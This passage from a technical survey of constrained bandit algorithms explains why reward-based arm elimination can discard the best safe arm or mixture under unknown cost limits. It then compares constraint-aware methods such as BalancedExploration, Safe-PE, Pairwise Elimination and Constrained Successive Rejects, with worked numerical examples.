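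When there are several limits, showing that an arm is safe can also take more tests than showing that it is unsafe. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider a drug developer who can test a compound's potency, toxicity and solubility separately. A safe compound has to meet every limit, so the difficulty of confirming its safety is the sum of 1/Δ² over all the limits. Breaking one limit is enough to make a compound unsafe, so the difficulty of showing that it is unsafe is 1/Δ² for the limit it breaks by the most. With three limits, a compound that meets each by 0.05 has a difficulty of 1,200, while one that breaks a single limit by 0.3 has a difficulty of about 11.

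Cai and Kandasamy prove a lower bound on the expected number of tests that includes the sum for the best safe arm and the single term for every deceiver. They assume that no mean lies exactly on a limit, where 1/Δ² would be infinite.

### When arms share structure

So far, the learner could find out about an arm only by sampling it. This is impractical when there are thousands of arms, but their costs may be related. Suppose that each arm is a blend of d ingredients and that its expected cost is v_a·μ, where v_a lists the amount of each ingredient in arm a and μ lists the ingredients' unknown costs per unit. The learner then has to estimate only the d entries of μ.

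Pacchiano and colleagues use regularised least squares, which finds the values of μ that best fit all the observed costs, with a small penalty on large values. Let μ̂ be this estimate and v_x the average of the lists v_a, weighted by the mixture x. Leaving aside a refinement for an arm whose cost is already known, the mixture's cost is, with high probability, within

β √( v_xᵀ V⁻¹ v_x )

of v_x·μ̂. The matrix V records how much the learner has sampled in each direction, and β grows roughly as √(d log t) after t rounds. We get the pessimistic set by adding this width to the estimated cost, and the optimistic set by subtracting it. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* also constructs both sets from a single least-squares estimate (2024).

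An arm the learner has never played can have a narrower confidence interval than the arms it has played. Suppose one arm contains only the first ingredient, another only the second, and a third equal parts of both. If the learner samples each pure arm n times, the blend's interval is about 0.71 times as wide as either pure arm's, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the noise. With Hoeffding widths, 530 samples of each pure arm give the same interval width for the blend's cost as 1,060 samples of the blend itself.

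Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give a definition that also covers non-linear costs. The learner keeps every cost function consistent with its data. An action belongs to the optimistic set if it is safe under at least one of these functions, and to the pessimistic set if it is safe under all of them. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (2024) constructs the two sets for a curved limit, using bounds on the limit's curvature and estimates of its slope.

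Sharing information helps only if the sampled arms differ in the right ways. Sampling the first ingredient alone gives no information about the cost of the second. In an extreme example from Sridharan and Yoo, the only action known to be safe uses no ingredients. That action has zero cost whatever μ is, so the learner learns nothing about μ by playing it. A learner that must stay safe in every round can play nothing else, so its pessimistic set never grows.

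The savings can be large when there are many arms and few ingredients. Gangrade and colleagues show that if only one of K unrelated arms is safe, confirming that a safe arm exists takes at least on the order of K/Δ² samples, where Δ is that arm's gap. With linear costs, their test needs d²/Δ² samples, up to logarithmic factors, however many arms there are. They also prove a lower bound of order d/Δ².

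These savings depend on the costs being linear. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, a linear model fitted to patients who took only one of them can classify the combination as safe. The confidence width doesn't reveal the mistake, because it measures noise in the data and is calculated as if the model were correct.

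## Why discarding arms goes wrong under constraints

A learner may need thousands of samples to find out whether an arm is safe, but far fewer to see that one arm has a higher reward than another. Elimination methods can therefore permanently discard the lower-reward arm before establishing whether the other is safe. Bollini and colleagues argue that this makes them unsuitable for constrained bandits. They wanted an algorithm that makes the same choices when someone repeats the experiment, and the leading algorithms of that kind all relied on elimination.

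### The argument in four steps

1. The learner's cost estimates may rule out mixtures with high rewards, either correctly or because of noise.
2. The best safe mixture may look poor beside those high-reward mixtures. A learner that compares rewards may discard an arm it needs before the cost data rule out the competition.
3. The learner may bring the arm back later, but the arm will have far fewer samples than the arms that stayed.
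4. The learner has to play mixtures, which may give the arms very different probabilities. Elimination proofs assume that it samples the surviving arms about equally.

In an ordinary bandit, the arm with the highest mean reward is the right choice regardless of how much the learner knows about the others. When a limit is unknown, the learner's view of which choice is best can change whenever its view of what is safe changes, so an arm it discarded early can turn out to be the best. Bollini and colleagues compare this to problems in which rewards drift over time, where the same can happen.

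### A safe arm discarded too early

Suppose the cost limit is 0.5 and there are two arms. Arm S is safe, with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.3. Arm D (not the arm D of the previous section) is a deceiver, with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.52. For now, the learner must find the best single safe arm, which is S.

We use 99% confidence intervals and assume that every average equals its true mean. The rewards differ by 0.3, so the reward intervals separate when each width falls below 0.15. This takes 118 samples of each arm, and successive elimination then discards S. D's cost is only 0.02 above the limit, so the learner can't show that D is unsafe until the width of its cost interval falls below 0.02, which takes 6,623 samples.

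| | Samples | Width | Reward interval | Cost interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D when S is discarded | 118 | 0.15 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.37 to 0.67 |
| S when it is discarded | 118 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| D when the learner exposes it | 6,623 | 0.02 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.54 |

When the learner discards S, it already has enough data to certify S as safe, since the cost interval for S lies wholly below the limit. It discards S in favour of an arm whose cost could be above or below the limit.

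By the time the learner detects that D violates the constraint, it has accumulated a violation of about 132. If removal is permanent, it has no permitted arm left. If it keeps playing D, the violation reaches about 2,000 after 100,000 rounds.

A stricter confidence level lengthens both delays by the same factor. With Slivkins's confidence width and a run of T = 10,000 rounds, the learner discards S after 819 samples of each arm but would need 46,052 samples to expose D, far more than the run allows.

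With these idealised averages, the reward comparison finishes before the deceiver is exposed whenever the deceiver exceeds the limit by less than half its lead in reward. Data from an arthritis drug trial, which Chen and colleagues use to test their methods, can illustrate both outcomes. A 300 mg dose helped 53.7% of patients and 29.3% had infections, compared with 46.9% and 18.4% for a 75 mg dose. Under their limit of 21% infections, 75 mg is the best safe dose and 300 mg is a deceiver. At 99% confidence, the learner would expose the higher dose after 385 samples, well before the reward comparison discarded the lower one after 2,292. If the limit were 28%, the lower dose would still be the best safe one, but exposing the higher dose would take about 15,700 samples, so the learner would wrongly discard the lower dose first.

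As with any deceiver, only cost data can show that D is the wrong choice. Faizal and Nair prove a lower bound on the probability of picking the wrong arm when there are two arms with normally distributed rewards and costs. For a safe arm and a deceiver, the bound depends on the smaller of the two arms' distances from the cost limit, which here is 0.02 for D, compared with 0.2 for S. It doesn't depend on the reward gap of 0.3.

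Faizal and Nair warn that removing unsafe arms first and comparing rewards afterwards can be far from optimal when the number of trials is fixed.

Keeping S wouldn't reveal any sooner that D exceeds the cost limit. The method of Chen and colleagues plays the arm with the highest plausible reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit. It would also play D until the cost data ruled it out, which takes on the order of log T / 0.02² plays. They also prove a lower bound for yes-or-no rewards and costs. In very long runs, any method that performs well on every such problem must play D at least about 1,250 ln T times, or roughly 17,000 times in a million rounds. So most of the violation that builds up before the learner rules out D would occur even without elimination. Elimination does its harm afterwards, because S is no longer available.

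### Bringing the arm back

The learner can restore S after finding that D violates the constraint, but S still has only its original 118 samples, and its confidence interval is about 7.5 times as wide as D's.

This matters when the learner has to compare S with other arms. Suppose a third arm, E, is also safe but has a reward of 0.5. The learner discards E after 67 samples because its reward is lower than D's. When the learner restores both arms, S's reward interval runs from 0.45 to 0.75 and E's from 0.30 to 0.70. The learner needs 1,060 samples of each to tell them apart, so nearly all of the sampling remains to be done after more than 6,000 rounds. If a second deceiver remains, the learner will immediately discard S again on the same reward comparison.

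Restoring a discarded arm also undermines the proof for successive elimination, which requires the surviving arms' reward intervals to have nearly equal widths. If two arms have 6,623 samples each and their intervals overlap, their true means differ by at most 0.08. If one of them has only 118 samples, the bound is 0.34. The learner could therefore have played one arm thousands of times and still be unable to rule out that the restored arm is much better.

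*Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2025) makes a similar point about problems in which the learner picks several arms at once. In its analysis, arms can be told apart only to within a confidence width set by a lower bound on every active arm's sample count, so one rarely sampled arm can make the comparison less precise for all the others.

A designer could make the learner play S alone until it caught up, which would take 6,505 rounds. This would lose no reward if S is the best safe arm, but could lose a lot if S is a poor one. Bollini and colleagues claim only that restoring arms breaks the standard analysis. A method with a catch-up rule might still work, but would need its own proof.

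### Discarding A, B or C

Discarding arms can cause problems besides timing. In the earlier three-arm example, the cost limit is 0.5 and the best safe mixture plays A (reward 0.9, cost 0.8) and B (reward 0.5, cost 0.2) with probability ½ each, for a reward of 0.7. It doesn't use C (reward 0.6, cost 0.5). The table shows the results of three simple rules, again with 99% intervals and averages equal to the true means.

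| Rule | Arms discarded | Samples of each before discarding | Choice left | Result per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard arms that are unsafe alone | A | 30 | C | 0.1 of reward lost |
| Discard the lowest-reward arm, then play only safe mixtures | B | 67 | C | 0.1 of reward lost |
| Keep discarding by reward and ignore cost | B, then C | 67, then 118 | A | 0.3 over the limit |

The first rule leaves the learner with B and C, which are both safe. If it then compares their rewards, it finds that C's is higher, discards B after 1,060 samples and plays C for the rest of the run. It loses about 1,100 in reward over 10,000 rounds, and the loss keeps growing by 0.1 per round.

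The second rule has the same result for a different reason. Without B to offset its cost, A can't be part of any safe mixture, so the learner can safely play only C, even though it hasn't discarded A.

Under the third rule, the learner plays A about 9,800 times in 10,000 rounds and accumulates a violation of about 2,940. Judged by reward alone, this run would be excellent, because it earns only about 62 less than playing A every time.

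A is unsafe on its own and B has the lowest reward, so these failures don't come from noise, and more samples would only make the learner more confident in discarding the wrong arm. The only arm it could safely discard is C, but C ranks in the middle on both reward and cost.

The same difficulty arises with S and D if the learner may mix them. The best safe mixture plays D with probability 10/11 and S with probability 1/11, for an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and a reward of about 0.87. Discarding S violates the cost limit by 0.02 per round, and discarding D after finding it unsafe lowers the reward to 0.6, so the learner has to keep both arms permanently.

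### Mixtures and equal sampling

Even an elimination method that kept exactly the right arms would have to stop sampling them equally. In an ordinary bandit, equal sampling does no lasting harm, because the learner eventually discards every arm that is clearly worse than the best. Under a binding limit, the best mixture may need two arms in unequal proportions. If the learner alternates between S and D, its average reward is 0.75 instead of 0.87, a loss of about 0.12 per round for as long as it continues. Alternating between A and B gives the right proportions in the three-arm example only because the limit is halfway between their costs.

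Equal sampling can also be unsafe. Sampling A, B and C equally has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, but if the learner discards B and samples A and C equally, the expected cost rises to 0.65.

If the learner plays the best mixture of S and D instead, it samples the arms unequally. After 10,000 rounds, it has about 9,091 samples of D and 909 of S. The 99% confidence width is 0.017 for D and 0.054 for S, about three times as wide, so a proof that relies on equal widths no longer applies.

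A method that keeps every arm can tolerate a wide interval on an arm it rarely plays, because that arm contributes little to the mixture's reward or cost. The analysis of DEBORA-S, which Bollini and colleagues designed for soft constraints, weights the width of each arm's interval by the probability of playing that arm. S's wide interval then adds only 0.054/11, or about 0.005, to the width of the mixture.

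### Phases of fixed length

The algorithms that Bollini and colleagues set out to replace also fix the length of each phase in advance. In *Replicable Bandits*, Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues (2022) call an algorithm replicable if, with high probability, two runs with the same internal random numbers but fresh rewards choose the same arms in the same order. They divide the T rounds into about log T phases of increasing length. In each phase, the learner plays every surviving arm equally often and discards inferior arms only when the phase ends.

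These replicable algorithms use phases so that they make far fewer estimates, since each new estimate is another chance for the two runs to diverge. If a UCB or elimination method made a replicable estimate in every round, the argument would require at least K²T² plays of each arm, which is 400 million for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

Bollini and colleagues raise two objections to fixed phases. The first is that the phase lengths don't depend on how likely the learner is to play each arm. If the learner plays two arms equally often, a phase of 1,000 rounds gives 500 samples of each. If it plays the best mixture of S and D, the same phase gives about 909 samples of D and 91 of S, which may be too few to estimate S well.

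Their other objection is that fixed phases don't suit methods that keep every arm. A UCB method never stops exploring, so it may pick an inferior arm at the start of a late phase because it has few samples of that arm. It must then play the arm until the phase ends. If each phase is twice as long as the one before, the last phase takes up about half the run, so an arm that loses 0.1 per round would lose about 500 over the last 5,000 of 10,000 rounds. This loss grows in proportion to T, so regret would not be sublinear. An elimination method would probably have discarded that arm by then, which is why fixed phases and elimination are used together.

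Bollini and colleagues instead end a phase once any arm's number of plays has doubled. In the unconstrained version of their method, if the learner picks an arm it has played ten times, the phase lasts at most ten more rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, there are at most 28 phases, so the learner still makes few estimates.

A designer can change the phase lengths without changing the rule for discarding arms, so these objections don't count against elimination itself. Bollini and colleagues accept that their variable phases are easy to use in elimination methods.

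Giving up elimination may also be a disadvantage in the ordinary problem. Bollini and colleagues' unconstrained method has a regret bound that depends on the reward gaps, and they say it matches the bound for the first of two algorithms by Esfandiari and colleagues up to constant factors. The second algorithm, which also uses elimination, improves on the first's bound by a factor of about log² T. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the second algorithm performs better in practice, but they give no reason to avoid elimination when there are no constraints.

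### How far the argument reaches

The examples above show that comparing rewards can discard the best safe mixture. Bollini and colleagues go further and call elimination "nonviable" in constrained bandits, but they argue only that elimination procedures "generally" fail to handle several objectives and that comparing rewards "could" discard that mixture. To rule out elimination altogether, they would have to prove that every rule for permanently removing arms has high regret or violation on some problem. In their appendices, they prove upper bounds for their own methods but no lower bound for elimination.

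Elimination can succeed with several objectives. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies objectives in a fixed order of importance, where less important ones only break ties. It proves that its elimination rule never discards the best arm as long as the confidence intervals hold. The rule uses the widest confidence interval among the remaining arms, so it allows for some arms having fewer samples. But an order of importance can't express a limit. The best of our three arms is A if reward comes first and B if low cost comes first, but neither is the best safe mixture.

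*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) gives a rule that is better suited to constrained learning. It discards an arm only if the data show that some mixture of other arms is better on every objective. With high reward and low cost as the objectives, the rule would discard C, because playing A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 gives a reward of 0.66 at a cost of 0.44. It would keep A and B, since no mixture has a higher reward than A or a lower cost than B. The paper doesn't study a limit on cost, but its rule shows that a learner can permanently discard arms and still keep those in a best mixture.

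The argument of Bollini and colleagues therefore applies to standard elimination by reward, and its strength depends on three features of the problem. One is that the costs are unknown. If the learner knew them and needed a single safe arm, it could exclude D before the first round. If mixtures were allowed, it could treat each corner of the set of safe mixtures as an arm, and successive elimination would keep the best corner. Knowing the costs wouldn't help a learner that compared the original arms by reward, because B would still have the lowest reward.

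It also matters whether the best choice is a mixture. If every arm has to be safe on its own, the learner is right to discard A, and it can finish with a single arm instead of playing several in unequal proportions. But it can still discard arms in the wrong order, as the example of S and D shows. It can avoid this mistake by not letting an arm of unknown safety eliminate a safe one. Elimination rules that take the constraint into account start from this principle.

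Finally, the argument depends on removal being permanent. Chen and colleagues also exclude arms that appear unsafe, but they recalculate the list of permitted arms in every round. Their confidence intervals widen slowly while an arm goes unplayed, so an excluded arm's lowest plausible cost can fall back to the limit, and the learner may then try the arm again. If an unlucky run of high costs led the learner to exclude the best safe arm, these trials give it a chance to correct the mistake.

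## Elimination rules that take the constraint into account

Elimination can work under an unknown limit if the rule for discarding arms or mixtures depends on cost as well as reward. A learner that needs a single safe arm can use a slightly modified version of successive elimination. A learner that can mix arms has to discard whole mixtures, or first find which arms the best mixture uses.

### Discarding single arms

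Suppose every arm has to be safe on its own. The learner certifies an arm as safe when its whole cost interval is at or below the limit, and as unsafe when the whole interval is above it. It samples the surviving arms in turn and discards an arm in only two cases:

- the learner has certified the arm as unsafe
- the arm's whole reward interval lies below that of an arm certified as safe.

If every interval contains its true mean throughout the run, the best safe arm never meets either condition for elimination. Its mean cost is at most the limit, so its cost interval can't lie wholly above the limit. Under the same assumption, any arm certified as safe is truly safe, so its mean reward is at most the best safe arm's, and its reward interval can't lie wholly above the best safe arm's.

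This rule corrects the mistake in the example of S (reward 0.6, cost 0.3) and the deceiver D (reward 0.9, cost 0.52) under a limit of 0.5. With 99% intervals and accurate averages, the learner certifies S as safe after 67 samples. D can't displace S, however high its reward, because the learner never certifies D as safe. After 6,623 samples of each arm, the learner discards D and keeps S. It discards the third arm, E (reward 0.5), after 1,060 samples because S has a higher reward. The rule doesn't reduce the violation that builds up before the learner discards D, so it suits a soft constraint rather than a hard one.

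The drawback is that an inferior safe arm may stay for a long time. Suppose only B (reward 0.5, cost 0.2) and C (reward 0.6, cost 0.49) remain. Their reward intervals separate after 1,060 samples of each, but the learner can't certify C as safe until it has 26,492. Until then it keeps playing B, and so loses about 2,500 more reward than if it had dropped B when the intervals separated. If C's cost were exactly 0.5, the learner would practically never certify it, and would play B in half of all rounds.

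The learner can avoid most of this loss by keeping B but sampling the surviving arms unequally. If it always plays the one with the highest plausible reward, as a UCB method does, it plays B less and less often.

### Discarding mixtures

If the learner can mix arms, the single-arm rule is wrong. In the three-arm example, it discards A (reward 0.9, cost 0.8), which makes up half of the best safe mixture.

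Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, apply elimination to the mixtures of arms. Their learner has budgets for d resources, one of which is time. Dividing a budget by the number of rounds gives a limit per round, such as 0.5 for a budget of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. Their method, BalancedExploration, extends successive elimination and works in phases of K rounds, with one round for each arm.

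1. Calculate confidence intervals for every arm's mean reward and mean costs. Consider all the sets of means that fit these intervals and those from earlier phases.
2. Keep every mixture that would be optimal under at least one of these sets of means, and discard the others for good.
3. Take each arm in turn and find the highest probability that any surviving mixture gives it. Choose a surviving mixture that gives the arm at least half of that probability, then draw an arm from this mixture and play it.
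4. Return to step 1 unless the time or another budget has run out.

The learner accepts half of the highest probability because there may be no surviving mixture that reaches the exact maximum. In step 2, it considers only optimal mixtures that use at most d arms and stay within every per-round limit under the assumed means.

In the three-arm example, suppose the averages equal the true means and every confidence width is 0.05. C's reward could then be as high as 0.65, while the best mixture of A and B could earn as little as 0.62. Playing only C may still be optimal, so the learner keeps this option and plays C with probability at least ½ in C's round.

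Once the widths fall below 0.03, C is not in the optimal mixture for any possible set of means. All the remaining mixtures play A with probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and B otherwise. The learner has stopped playing C but kept both the unsafe arm and the arm with the lowest reward, because the best mixture requires both.

Step 3 also answers the objection by Bollini and colleagues that an arm may have too few samples when the learner needs it. A discarded mixture never returns, so any surviving mixture was available in every earlier phase. In the arm's own round of each of those phases, the learner played the arm with at least half the probability it has in the surviving mixture. After p phases, an arm with probability q in that mixture has therefore been played about pq/2 times or more, and its confidence width is at most of order 1/√(pq). Weighted by q, this adds at most about √(q/p)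 to the mixture's width, a bound that shrinks as p grows.

If S and D are the only arms, each phase has two rounds and the best mixture plays S with probability 1/11. After 10,000 rounds (5,000 phases), S has been played at least about 227 times. Its 99% confidence width may still be as large as 0.108, but that adds only 0.01 to the width for the mixture's cost.

If the budgets grow in proportion to T, BalancedExploration has regret of at most order √(dKT), up to logarithmic factors. The proof by Badanidiyuru and colleagues also bounds how far each chosen mixture can exceed the per-round limit, and adding up these bounds gives a positive violation of at most the same order. The method discards mixtures permanently, and an arm drops out when no surviving mixture uses it. It is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that elimination is "nonviable" in constrained bandits.

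However, nobody can run the method as it stands, because Badanidiyuru and colleagues define the optimisation in step 3 mathematically but do not say how to implement the search it requires over the possible means and the mixtures together. They present the result as a proof that an algorithm with this regret exists, and offer a second, fast algorithm that puts prices on the resources.

### Discarding directions

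*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) uses elimination under a hard constraint with limit b. Its method, Safe-PE (safe phased elimination), is for actions the learner can scale up or down.

For example, a doctor may choose one of several drugs for each patient and give any dose between zero and that drug's maximum. The method assumes that expected reward and expected cost are both proportional to the dose. The best dose of a useful drug is then the largest safe one, so the doctor must learn which drug to use and how high its dose can safely go. In the general problem, each action is a list of d numbers. Scaling an action changes its size but not its direction, and the learner eliminates directions instead of individual actions.

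The limit b must be above zero, and the learner must know at the start a bound S on the size of the unknown reward and cost vectors. An action of size b/S is then safe whatever the true costs are. The noise must also be independent across rounds and rarely extreme.

1. Start each drug at a dose of b/S, or at its maximum dose if that is lower.
2. Run a phase twice as long as the one before. In each round, give the drug whose current dose has the widest confidence interval.
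3. Estimate the rewards and costs from this phase's data, and discard any drug whose reward is too low.
4. For each remaining drug, scale the maximum dose down until the upper end of its cost interval is within the limit. Use this dose in the next phase unless the current one is higher, and return to step 2.

In step 3, a simple comparison of rewards could discard the best drug. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and S is 1, so every drug starts at 0.2 of a full dose. A full dose of drug P helps 80% of patients and harms 40%, while a full dose of drug Q helps 50% and harms 15%. At the starting dose, P helps 16% of patients and Q helps 10%. But the limit allows a full dose of Q, which helps 50%, and only half a dose of P, which helps 40%.

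Safe-PE therefore discards a drug only if its estimated reward falls short of the leading drug's by more than the sum of their confidence widths and an allowance for the extra reward the drug may earn at a higher dose. This allowance is 2S/b times that drug's width, or ten widths in the example, and it shrinks as the estimates improve.

The proof that the best direction survives elimination is similar to the proof for single arms. The leading action is certified as safe, so its true reward can't exceed that of the best safe action. The widths cover the errors in the estimated rewards, and the allowance covers the reward lost while the action in the best direction is still too small.

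With high probability, Safe-PE takes only safe actions and its regret is of order √(dT)/b², up to logarithmic factors. The number of directions affects this bound only through a logarithm. ROFUL, a method in the same paper that keeps every direction, has a regret bound of order d√T/b. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set S to 1, Safe-PE has the smaller bound only when d is greater than 1/b², or more than 25 dimensions when the limit b is 0.2.

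In a simulation with ten dimensions, ROFUL had lower regret than Safe-PE. Hutchinson and colleagues note that UCB methods often do better than elimination in practice, even when elimination has the better regret bound.

### When reward is the constraint

Juneja, Joe-Wong and Yağan (2025), in *Pairwise Elimination with Instance-Dependent Guarantees for Bandits with Cost Subsidy*, swap the roles of reward and cost. The learner knows what each arm costs and wants to spend as little as possible, but the expected reward must reach a threshold. For example, an advertiser choosing between email, phone calls and home visits may want the cheapest option that brings in at least 80% as many sales as home visits do. Home visits are the reference arm, and the advertiser doesn't know in advance how many sales they bring in.

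Under Pairwise Elimination, the learner tests the arms in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. It samples the arm and the reference until it has enough data on both for a check. If T is 10,000, the first four checks come after 19, 63, 207 and 647 samples of each. There are three possible results:

- if the arm's reward is certainly high enough, the learner plays the arm for the rest of the run
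- if the reward is certainly too low, the learner discards the arm and tests the next cheapest
- if the data don't settle the question, the learner collects more samples and checks again.

The learner reuses the reference arm's samples in later tests. If every cheaper arm fails, it plays the reference arm.

The learner discards an arm only for missing the threshold, never because another arm has a higher reward. Because the costs are known, it can test the arms in order of increasing cost, so the first arm to pass is the lowest-cost acceptable one. If the rewards were known and the costs unknown, the learner could test the arms from highest reward to lowest and keep the first one it could certify as safe. This would not work if both were unknown, because the right order would be unknown too.

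Juneja and colleagues measure two kinds of regret. Cost regret is the spending above the cost of the cheapest acceptable arm, and quality regret is how far the reward falls below the threshold. For both, a gain in one round can't offset a loss in another. Both regrets grow at most in proportion to log T. When the reference arm is known, this growth rate matches the lower bounds up to constant factors.

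If the threshold is a fraction of the best arm's reward, the learner must also find out which arm is best. The extended method, PE-CS, first uses elimination to choose the reference arm and then tests all the cheaper arms against it. Arms eliminated for low reward in the first stage are still candidates in the second, so they aren't discarded too early. PE-CS also has logarithmic regret, but it isn't optimal on every problem. If two arms are almost equally good, the learner may spend many rounds finding out which is better, although either would give nearly the same threshold.

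Juneja and colleagues tested the methods on data from MovieLens and Goodreads, with 20 film genres and eight book genres as the arms. They used each genre's average rating as its mean reward. They had no data on royalties, so they drew the costs at random. Each run lasted five million rounds.

With a known reference arm, Pairwise Elimination did better than an adapted UCB method when the threshold was close to the reference arm's reward, and when the reference arm was in the cheaper half of the arms. In the harder version, PE-CS did better than both a UCB method and ETC-CS, which explores for a fixed period and then commits to one arm. TS-CS, which samples randomly from plausible rewards, had lower average regret than PE-CS, but its regret was still rising slowly at the end, while PE-CS had settled on the best arm.

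The UCB method and TS-CS both play the cheapest arm that currently looks acceptable. Juneja and colleagues explain that a few poor early results can make the learner repeatedly exclude an acceptable arm. In a separate test with a threshold of 0.76, most runs of the UCB method and several of TS-CS failed when one arm had a reward of 0.78.

The main comparisons add cost regret to quality regret, which treats one unit of each as equally important. Because the costs are drawn at random, the totals show how the algorithms behave but not how much a real streaming service would save.

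### Identifying the useful arms first

Li and colleagues return to budgets and mixtures, but their learner looks for arms it needs rather than arms it can discard. Their two-phase method measures an arm's importance as described earlier, by how much the best achievable reward falls when the learner cannot use that arm.

In the first phase, the learner plays every arm once in each pass. It then calculates a pessimistic value for the best mixture of arms, using the lowest plausible rewards and the highest plausible costs. For each arm, it calculates an optimistic value for the best mixture without that arm. If the pessimistic value is higher than this optimistic value, the best mixture must use the arm.

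The learner tests each resource in a similar way, by solving the linear programme with a penalty for leaving any of that resource unused. The penalty makes no difference if the best solution uses up the resource anyway, so if the penalty certainly lowers the optimal value, the resource isn't binding.

The learner also uses the tests to decide when to end the first phase. If the linear programme has a unique, non-degenerate solution, there are as many useful arms as binding resources. The useful arms and the non-binding resources therefore add up to d, the total number of resources, and the phase ends when the learner has found d of them.

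In the three-arm example, the resources are time and cost, and both are binding. With 99% intervals and accurate averages, after 1,884 samples of each arm the learner confirms that it needs A, and after 3,562 it confirms that it needs B. Having found two useful arms, it stops and leaves out C. By then it has lost about 356 in reward.

The guarantee by Li and colleagues requires wider intervals that hold throughout the run. With these intervals, the first phase of a million-round run would take about 37,000 samples of each arm, or 11% of the run in total. Their proven upper limit is about 1.6 million samples of each arm, which is more than the whole run.

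In the second phase, the learner plays only the useful arms. In every round it solves the linear programme again with the resources it has left, so it uses less of a resource if it has used too much. If it kept to a fixed share per round, random variation could leave an amount of order √T of one resource unused when another ran out. With the adjustment, the expected amount left over doesn't grow with T, and the total regret is of order log T.

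This result depends on the budgets growing in proportion to T and on the solution being unique. If C's reward were 0.7 instead of 0.6, C alone would be as good as the mixture of A and B. No single arm would then be necessary, so the first phase would continue until the budget ran out. A near tie makes the phase very long for the same reason.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that equal sampling in the first phase may play inferior arms too often. They suggest a version that skips this phase and solves the linear programme with all the arms from the start. They conjecture that it is optimal but leave the proof open.

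### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the learner discards | What it must know or assume | Computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified-safe rule | Single arms | The limit applies to each arm | Comparing intervals | The best safe arm survives with high probability |
| BalancedExploration | Mixtures | Budgets and T | No implementation given for one step | Regret of order √(dKT) if budgets grow with T |
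| Safe-PE | Directions | Linear rewards and costs, a bound on their size, and T | Estimates updated once per phase | Every action safe with high probability, regret of order √(dT)/b² |
| Pairwise Elimination | Arms with too little reward | Costs, a reference arm and T | Comparing two arms at a time | Cost and quality regret of order log T |
| Two-phase method | Arms the best mixture doesn't need | Budgets and T, and a unique, non-degenerate solution | Several linear programmes per pass, then one per round | Regret of order log T |

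The table leaves out logarithmic factors in the √T bounds. The log T bounds grow more slowly with T, but they become very large when the gaps between arms are small, whereas the √T bounds hold however small the gaps are.

A learner that can mix arms can choose between BalancedExploration and the two-phase method. BalancedExploration has the more general guarantee but has no implementation. The two-phase method can be run, but it may take very long when two solutions are nearly tied. Both are designed for budgets, and neither keeps the expected cost within the limit in every round. Safe-PE keeps it within the limit in every round, but only for actions that the learner can scale.

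## Choosing one safe arm after a period of testing

In many problems, the learner can test the arms first and commit to one afterwards. A drug company, for example, may study several compounds in the laboratory and then develop only one. The learner is judged only on its final recommendation, not on the rewards and costs during testing, so it can sample unsafe arms freely. Learning theorists call this pure exploration.

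The task has two versions. With a fixed budget, the learner has T samples and tries to minimise the probability of a wrong recommendation. It must choose when the samples run out, however unclear the data are. With a fixed confidence level, the learner must keep that probability below a chosen δ, such as 5%, and tries to use as few samples as possible. It can continue until it has enough evidence, but it can't know in advance how long that will take.

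### How hard two arms are to tell apart

Constrained Successive Rejects (Constrained-SR), by Faizal and Nair, works with a fixed budget. It extends successive rejects, which discards the arm with the lowest average reward at the end of each phase. Under a limit, the learner has to judge each arm by two averages, so it needs another way to decide which arm is worst.

Faizal and Nair define a gap between any two arms. The better arm of a pair is the one the learner should recommend if those were its only choices. If both are unsafe, that is the arm with the lower cost. The examples in the table use a cost limit of 0.5 and four arms: S (reward 0.6, cost 0.3), the deceiver D (reward 0.9, cost 0.52), the safe arm E (reward 0.5) and a new arm F (reward 0.3, cost 0.55).

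| Better arm | Other arm | Gap before the cap | Example | Gap after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe, lower reward | Difference in reward | S and E: 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe | Deceiver | Other arm's excess over the limit | S and D: 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Safe | Unsafe, lower reward | Larger of the reward difference and the excess | S and F: 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe, higher cost | Difference in cost | D and F: 0.03 | 0.02 |

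The cap is the distance between the better arm's cost and the limit, which is 0.2 for S and 0.02 for D. It is needed because the learner must also learn whether the better arm is safe, which gets harder as that arm's cost approaches the limit. The full definition also rescales rewards and costs by how noisy they are, but this makes no difference here if both are equally noisy.

Under Faizal and Nair's two-arm lower bound, mentioned earlier, the error probability can't fall faster than about exp(−TΔ²), where Δ is the capped and rescaled gap. The bound applies to every method that finds the right answer on all such problems when T is large enough, and it is the reason for using these gaps to decide which arm to discard.

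### The elimination rule

With K arms, Constrained-SR has K − 1 phases.

1. Sample the surviving arms equally often, up to the number of samples scheduled for the phase.
2. Choose a provisional leader. This is the arm with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is within the limit. If no arm looks safe, it is the arm with the lowest average cost.
3. Use the averages to estimate the capped gap between the leader and each other surviving arm.
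4. Discard the arm with the largest gap and start the next phase.
5. After the last phase, recommend the remaining arm, and report that a safe arm exists if this arm's average cost is within the limit.

With S, D, E and F and a budget of 10,000, each remaining arm has 1,579 samples after the first phase, 2,105 after the second and 3,157 after the third. If the averages are accurate, the learner discards F, then E, then D. D, the deceiver, lasts until the third phase because it is the hardest arm to tell apart from S, so the learner judges it on the most data.

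Ties are common because of the cap. If the leader's average cost is only 0.01 below the limit, no gap can be more than 0.01, and several arms may have exactly that gap. If any of the tied arms look unsafe, the learner discards the one with the highest average cost. Otherwise it discards the one with the lowest average reward. Faizal and Nair explain that a leader so close to the limit may turn out to be unsafe, and the learner would then need a safe arm to replace it.

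### Comparison with Infeasible First

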